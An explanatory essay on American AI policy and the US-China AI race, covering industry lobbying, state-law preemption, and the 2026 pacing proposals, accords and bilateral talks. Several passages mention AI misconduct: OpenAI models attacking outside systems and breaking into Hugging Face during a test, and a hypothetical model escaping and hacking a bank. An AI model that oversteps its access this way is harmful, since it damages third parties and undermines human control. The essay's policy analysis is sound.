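Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, according to CRA (2021), an association of computing researchers. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other 13 members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google.

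The commission finished its work in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They considered China an equal in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. They also took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, which its State Council had announced in 2017.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* mostly called for the government to do more. It recommended doubling non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, the kind of fixed lead that Sullivan abandoned eighteen months later. The commissioners believed in the race, but they still asked for safeguards, including better testing of military AI, protection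 for civil liberties, and a public commitment that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Some commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the commission's proposals. One proposal was a national research network that would include cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell. VentureBeat reported that the Microsoft and Google scientists abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, but mentioned no abstention by Oracle's Catz or Amazon's Jassy. A commission on AI needed members who understood the industry. Their interests don't make their account of China wrong, but it is harder to tell how much of the proposed spending the rivalry required.

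### Who promoted the race, and what they asked for

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race to influence policy. A Transformer article by one of the four, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws on the study. The article covers three periods, and its evidence is mostly public: newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' policy proposals, government contracts and political donations.

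| Period | Who promoted the race | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Facebook, and military suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI | Lighter regulation of American technology companies, and more military spending on AI |
| Biden administration, 2021–2025 | Schmidt, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner | Chip export controls, and more compute and energy |
| Trump administration, from 2025 | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer rules, faster data-centre construction and, in Nvidia's case, freer chip exports |

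According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". China's 2017 national plan had no target for AGI.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified at a Senate hearing on privacy because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The same argument would have applied to almost any regulation of Facebook.

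Several promoters of the race profited from it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner, who had called for a vast expansion of computing and energy, started a fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may still believe his argument, since people often invest in what they expect to happen.

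OpenAI's 2025 proposals for Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it to support every request, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI would have wanted that change even without Chinese competition, because authors and publishers were suing the company. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government support and freedom from regulation.

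Companies have also used the race to support opposite policies. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the best chips but saw an opportunity in getting the world to use American technology. Nvidia called the controls misguided. These executives disagree partly about whether winning means building AGI first, which would make selling chips to a rival foolish, or having the most customers, which would make refusing to sell foolish.

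Anthropic has argued for some government oversight on the same grounds. In its 2025 submission, it supported American dominance in AI and asked federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI and to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly. That June, Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt an instrument.

The study's evidence shows that companies used the race to ask for things they already wanted, but it can't show how much their arguments changed officials' minds. The companies' self-interest also doesn't settle whether China is racing. The Transformer article notes that China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, though the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. Transformer is connected to people on one side of the dispute, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also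 paid for work at two research organisations that influenced Biden's chip policy. The article discloses this and still criticises the policy's assumptions.

### "Winning the Race"

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety information about their most powerful models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that the decision had been right. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so Sacks was using it to defend a decision Trump had already made.

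Six months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race". Its first sentence says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the introduction compares this with the space race, a comparison Schmidt's commission had rejected four years earlier. The White House expected the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, so by its own account the United States was competing more for customers and influence than for an AI system powerful enough to decide the race.

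The plan has 30 policy headings but refers to China in only three places. The White House complained that China had expanded its electricity grid while America's stagnated, proposed testing Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, and wanted to counter Chinese influence in international organisations. Elsewhere it wrote of unnamed rivals and adversaries. Its proposals depend on the race to different degrees:

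| Need for a rival | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pointless without one | Chip export controls, and intelligence on foreign AI projects |
| Useful with or without one | Retraining workers, research into how models work, and standards for deepfakes in court |
| Defended as part of the race, but attractive to supporters for other reasons | Faster permits for data centres, pressure on states with "burdensome" AI rules, and a review of consumer-protection cases |

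The White House also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. It is hard to see how this would help America win the AI race.

Despite the race, the administration proposed some safeguards, including research into controlling AI and government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also wanted to stop people ordering dangerous DNA by requiring federally funded laboratories to use suppliers that screened their customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than trust them to comply. But the rule would apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers, and most of the proposed safety work for AI developers was voluntary.

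The plan came out just before an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes a security dilemma, in which an announcement meant to rally Americans weakened the Chinese who wanted their own country to be careful.

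### The fight over state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

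In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote was on the whole bill, so it is poor evidence of how many members wanted the ban. The head of one trade association called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

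The argument failed in the Senate. According to Construction Dive, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz tried unsuccessfully to save the ban with a compromise. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they had lost. Still, many senators who wanted to beat China also wanted states to be able to protect children, musicians and consumers.

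The administration then tried to discourage state laws without going through Congress. In the Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, it proposed limiting some federal funds for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025) reported that critics called this the ban under another name. The proposal was weaker than the ban, since states could keep their laws if they risked losing the money, and the White House said it would respect "prudent laws".

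On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against differing state AI regulations. The Oxford Blue describes the order as an attempt to stop these regulations from stifling innovation and trade between states. Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how much states needed the money.

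The best argument for these measures is that complying with fifty different sets of rules costs companies more, which would be true even without competition from China. But the obvious remedy is a single national standard, which Google requested in 2025. The House would have blocked state rules for ten years without putting a comparable federal law in place.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour the AI industry's agenda and opposes policies it believes would help China gain AI superiority.

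### The order Trump postponed

By spring 2026, officials and bankers worried about the hacking skills of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The White House drafted an executive order under which companies could share new models with the government before releasing them. Sharing would have been voluntary, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Particle News' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that officials would have had up to 90 days to examine a model, and that the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licences.

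Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Trump's explanation may be incomplete. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quoted people who said that several chief executives could not attend, and found the reason for the delay not entirely clear. Fortune (2026) reported that technology leaders had lobbied Trump against the order, though much of his political base favoured regulation. Particle News names David Sacks among the lobbyists and, by some accounts, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg. The executives' absence might explain a new date, but Trump said he disliked the order itself,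 so the China argument probably mattered. It may have been the lobbyists' most effective argument without being their main concern.

The order could have reduced the United States' lead only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. If every American company had waited the full 90 days while every Chinese company released its models immediately, the gap between publicly available models would have shrunk to about four months. It would not have kept shrinking with each release, because a company could have trained its next model while officials examined the last one. Companies could also have used the new models internally during the review, and Chinese officials already review models before their public release.

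The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, so the postponement lasted twelve days.

### The case against giving up rules for speed

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country gives up safety rules to win the race and plans to restore them once it is safely ahead. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first. He then points out that the bargain makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

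- The lead that a country gains will last.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri disputes the first by citing the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. The gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on the website where people compare anonymous answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures overstate the change. The best models were close to the highest achievable score on MMLU, which left little room for a gap, and the website gap was back up to 2.7% by March 2026. Chinese developers have stayed close behind without overtaking, so American developers seem able to keep renewing a lead of several months, but nothing suggests that a short burst of deregulation would make it permanent.

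Abiri's case against the third assumption is stronger. He expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. An American model can cause all of these harms without China's involvement. For example, an American lab's lead did not protect Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into it in July 2026.

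Abiri sees a milder version of the same bargain in China. The government dropped two requirements between the draft and final versions of its 2023 chatbot rules: a general licensing requirement and a demand for accurate output that companies could not realistically meet. It kept its censorship rules and security assessments. Abiri compares the result to mutually assured destruction because each country can find evidence that the other is loosening its rules.

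Other critics attack the idea of a race itself. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that the United States and China compete and that an American lead is worth having. But they deny that either country can win in a lasting way without conquering or disabling the other. They also argue that faster progress by the leader can help the follower. OpenAI kept the method behind its o1 model secret, but the release itself showed competitors such as DeepSeek that reasoning models worked. Anthropic has since accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own.

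Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson acknowledge exceptions. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept their leads for decades because their factories and skills are hard to copy. These cases support investing in chips and energy more than they support removing safety rules for AI models.

Arbel and Tokson's answer on self-improving AI is less convincing. They argue that a follower would soon catch up after its own systems began to improve themselves, unless the returns were exponential. But while progress is speeding up, a lag of a few months can amount to years of progress, as Aschenbrenner's argument assumes. The follower catches up only if it can copy the leader or if progress levels off. Arbel and Tokson expect progress to level off because hardware and electricity are limited, but nobody knows how soon.

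They want governments to regulate AI as they do medicines and cars, by weighing each rule's benefits against its costs. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has come close to prejudging that comparison for military AI, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### What safety rules cost

Defenders of deregulation reply that complying with rules takes time and money, and that a rival may not adopt them. Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Vice President JD Vance argued that onerous regulation would unfairly help established companies. He has a point, because a $2 million annual legal bill is trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by exempting small developers, as California did.

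The point about rivals is harder to answer. An American rule doesn't make Chinese models safer, and if it lets a careless Chinese company take the lead, it could make the world more dangerous. That depends on the size of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing rule shortens the American lead by a month, which raises the chance of a disastrous Chinese victory by 1 percentage point. If the rule also cuts the chance of an equally disastrous American accident by 2 points, even someone who fears China should support it, unless the race is so close that losing a month raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 5 points instead.

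There is little direct evidence on that delay. Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation and cites research on environmental regulation. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also benefited from subsidies.

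Research on software gives the defenders better support. A 2022 study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. But the GDPR applied to millions of small developers, while most proposals to regulate frontier AI would cover a handful of very rich companies.

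Privacy rules also delayed Google's chatbot Bard, which reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch. During the delay, Europeans could not use Bard and Google lost some customers, but Google could still improve the model. A rule about release can therefore set a developer back much less in a technological race than a rule that limits training.

California's newer law on safety plans and reports is the closest thing to a test of whether regulation slows frontier developers. AI progress has not visibly slowed since the law took effect in January 2026, but most large companies were already publishing such documents, so this is weak evidence about how stricter rules, such as compulsory testing by outsiders, would affect progress.

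Fear of falling behind can shape policy even when the goal is not AGI, as it has in the European Union. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, the European Commission said it aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness. It planned up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, mainly so that European companies and researchers would depend less on foreign technology. More computing power would help with that even if Europe never built the world's best model. The same fear has affected the EU's safety rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months.

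## The attempts to slow the race in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of three rival companies said they agreed. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and warn each other of serious incidents. These events tested whether competitors who fear one another can slow down. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their work, but no agreement required anyone to slow down, and the best public models were still improving at least as fast as before.

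### Why Amodei changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense when others first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models, by contrast, give researchers plenty of real failures to learn from.

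Two developments persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models attacked outside systems during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

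His point about 2023 is only partly convincing. Technical research did need better models, but a slower pace since then would have given governments time to write laws, train inspectors and open talks with China. None of that required a powerful model, and Amodei now wants all of it quickly.

### The three steps

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Companies would continue to train new models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

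1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
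3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second more credible. In February, Anthropic had dropped its firm promise to pause, partly because it expected rivals to carry on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built.

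### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

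A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can improve its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow an extremely fast take-off, because a company could go through up to 26 generations in a year if building each one took no time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule therefore matters little while a new generation takes months to build, but would matter a great deal if AI shortened that to days.

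Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the US government to seek an agreement with China while keeping US chip export controls.

### How much time a lead can buy

This condition limits how far Amodei thinks democracies can slow down. According to Bauschard's summary, he thinks American companies can slow only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose the lead is eight months, which is close to recent estimates. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at full speed, the lead would run out after 16 months, and safety researchers would have gained eight months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same eight months.

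Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. By his reasoning, a slowdown in democracies alone would probably not be enough, and either China would have to slow too or the democracies' lead would have to grow. Chinese companies might slow without an agreement if much of their progress comes from copying American models, but nobody knows how much they would slow.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. If China ignored a three-month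 pause, the American lead would shrink by three months, a real but limited loss.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about how much freedom the United States has to pace AI development. He argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this matters more as AI takes over research, because extra chips can run extra AI researchers. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies split the US compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. On Epoch AI's older estimate of a five-to-one US advantage, each would have only as much as the Chinese project. The compute advantage therefore protects the United States best if its companies cooperate, which pacing requires anyway.

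Critics on the other side think any slowdown is a mistake. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win the race, and thinks Amodei's plan threatens both: supplying the free, downloadable models on which everyone else builds, and reaching superintelligence first. China already leads in downloadable models, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. Leavy is right that requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could hold back American competitors to Qwen, because that requirement would be very hard to apply to a model anybody can copy. His point about superintelligence is weaker, because Amodei's limit is meant to prevent the slowdown from giving China the lead.

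Bauschard questions the limit itself. Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Chinese developers would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that Amodei has asserted this danger without demonstrating it. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities, so the contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests. But Amodei doesn't show how a better model would lead to military domination, and the plan depends on that step. If China could do little with a lead of a few months, democracies could safely slow down for longer than Amodei allows.

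### Rivals who agreed and critics who did not

Katja Grace had asked in April, in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), what made it so difficult to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She pointed out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI is a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The reaction to Amodei's first essay gave her some support. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). But agreeing required no sacrifice, and each could go on racing while he waited for the others.

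Rod Trent thinks the proposal serves Anthropic's business. He says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the company from competitors. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. In September the leader was arguably Anthropic, which was also about to sell shares to the public. This explains Amodei's position better than Musk's, since an equal slowdown would keep Musk's company behind. Musk may share the fear, or he may have expected that no real limit would follow.

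The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting companies police themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Without such a requirement, Karpf expects evaluators to be more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain its client Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

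Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who worked alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs there, and evaluators who earned as much would probably depend on the same investors. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

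A law could fix the last problem, and Amodei has asked for one. Karpf replies that Amodei supports only rules that Anthropic already follows. That criticism was fair in September but has been less so since November, because a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would be much stricter than Anthropic's own 14. Even with a law, the problem of pay would remain, as it does for bank supervisors, who can also earn more by going to work for banks.

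### Competition law

In the United States, a company can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so may break the law. To customers, an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like a cartel. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. AI companies would have nearly the opposite motive, because they would be slowing down for safety, but they would still be agreeing to compete less.

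Four consumers filed the first lawsuit almost immediately, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements. They based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case may fail, but it gives executives a reason to say less to each other about slowing down.

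An article in Lawfare argues that legal risks, both real and imagined, discourage companies from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional statement like this may be as close as a company can come to promising a pause without taking on legal risk.

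*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes another way to organise safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because competitors with a broad exemption could also discuss prices or ways to keep newcomers out. A law that set the same limit on the pace of development for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything with each other.

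### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", so the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. He also praised their "tremendous self-policing", which Karpf had warned against twelve days earlier.

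None of the terms Basu describes limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the matter as settled, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He had promised this before the accord existed, so we can't infer much from it about whether the accord works. A binding law is more likely than it was, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). But Trump can veto bills, and Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

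### One agreement in two texts

Trump and Xi Jinping had ended a three-day summit in Washington a few days before the accord. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI, to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each government published its own version of the AI agreement, and both versions appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com:

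| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean today's systems, but a treaty that limited "super intelligence" would need to define it.

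A more serious gap is that both texts omit basic details of how the channel would work. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could still be useful between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an American company's model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. Washington would want to call quickly for its own sake, since that could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a warning needs evidence, such as records of what the model did.

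### From Washington to Shenzhen

The American position soon became less clear. By 2 October, The Star had run the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun this work. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports his view that they should show how competition and responsible leadership can go together. He wanted the agenda to include checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary of the plan did not mention them.

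Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting during a new dispute over AI chips. The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

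If both sides accept this, it goes further than the agreement of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported no such military agreement. Its article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It also says Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

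A rule about military decisions would not slow AI development. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The AI dialogue was due in November, but by the 17th the governments had not announced a date. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's account mentioned a session. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

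### Britain's Manchester Compact

At the Shenzhen summit Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Eleven days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed global rules and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

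The G20 is a good forum because it includes both the United States and China. Xi has used almost the same words about human control, and Trump's government accepted outside evaluators in its own accord. Agreement on general principles is therefore possible, but agreement on speed, which is not among Burnham's four topics, is much less likely.

### Catching a cheat

A pact to slow down is worth joining only if each side would find out in time that the other was cheating. The two-country example from the first section can show how quickly. Suppose a country earns 4 a month while both sides hold back, 5 while it alone races, and 2 while both race. A two-year agreement is worth 24 × 4 = 96 if both keep it. A country that cheats from the start, and whose rival discovers this after *d* months and races too, earns

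5*d* + 2(24 − *d*) = 48 + 3*d*.

Cheating is worthwhile only if *d* is more than 16 months, so inspectors who would catch a cheater within a year are good enough, even if they miss a great deal. But this assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once both sides race. If a few months of secret self-improvement produced a lasting lead, even early discovery might come too late. People who believe a decisive advantage is possible therefore need much stricter inspections than people who don't.

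Inspectors could most easily check the number of chips and the electricity used, but this would not be enough for long, because researchers also find better methods, which need no new buildings. If methods continue to halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a training run at a fixed compute limit would achieve as much in eight months' time as one twice its size does today. Evaluators inside a company could see such improvements, but Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their best laboratories. Countries can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

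Each government also has reasons to doubt the other's motives. American officials believe Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials see that the United States asks for cooperation while tightening its chip controls in the week of a summit, and that it would still be ahead if both sides slowed equally. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This would not slow either side, but each could check whether the other's information was accurate before relying on it for something more important.

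### Has anyone slowed down?

Some companies have changed their schedules, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is the clearest case since Amodei's first essay, because no incident forced it.

The public measurements show no slowdown. Two months after Amodei called for one, Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its rivals were also releasing models quickly. Companies had probably planned and largely trained these models before September, so their release is poor evidence of whether anyone took the call seriously.

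Anthropic's delay will also be hard to detect later. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, six weeks of progress would add 1.6 points on the index, much less than the jump from one model to the next. If its rivals keep going, the delay may change which company leads without changing how good the best model is. A real slowdown would be easier to see in figures that companies do not usually publish, such as how much compute they use for new training runs and how soon they start using a new model to develop its successor. Embedded evaluators could report both figures.
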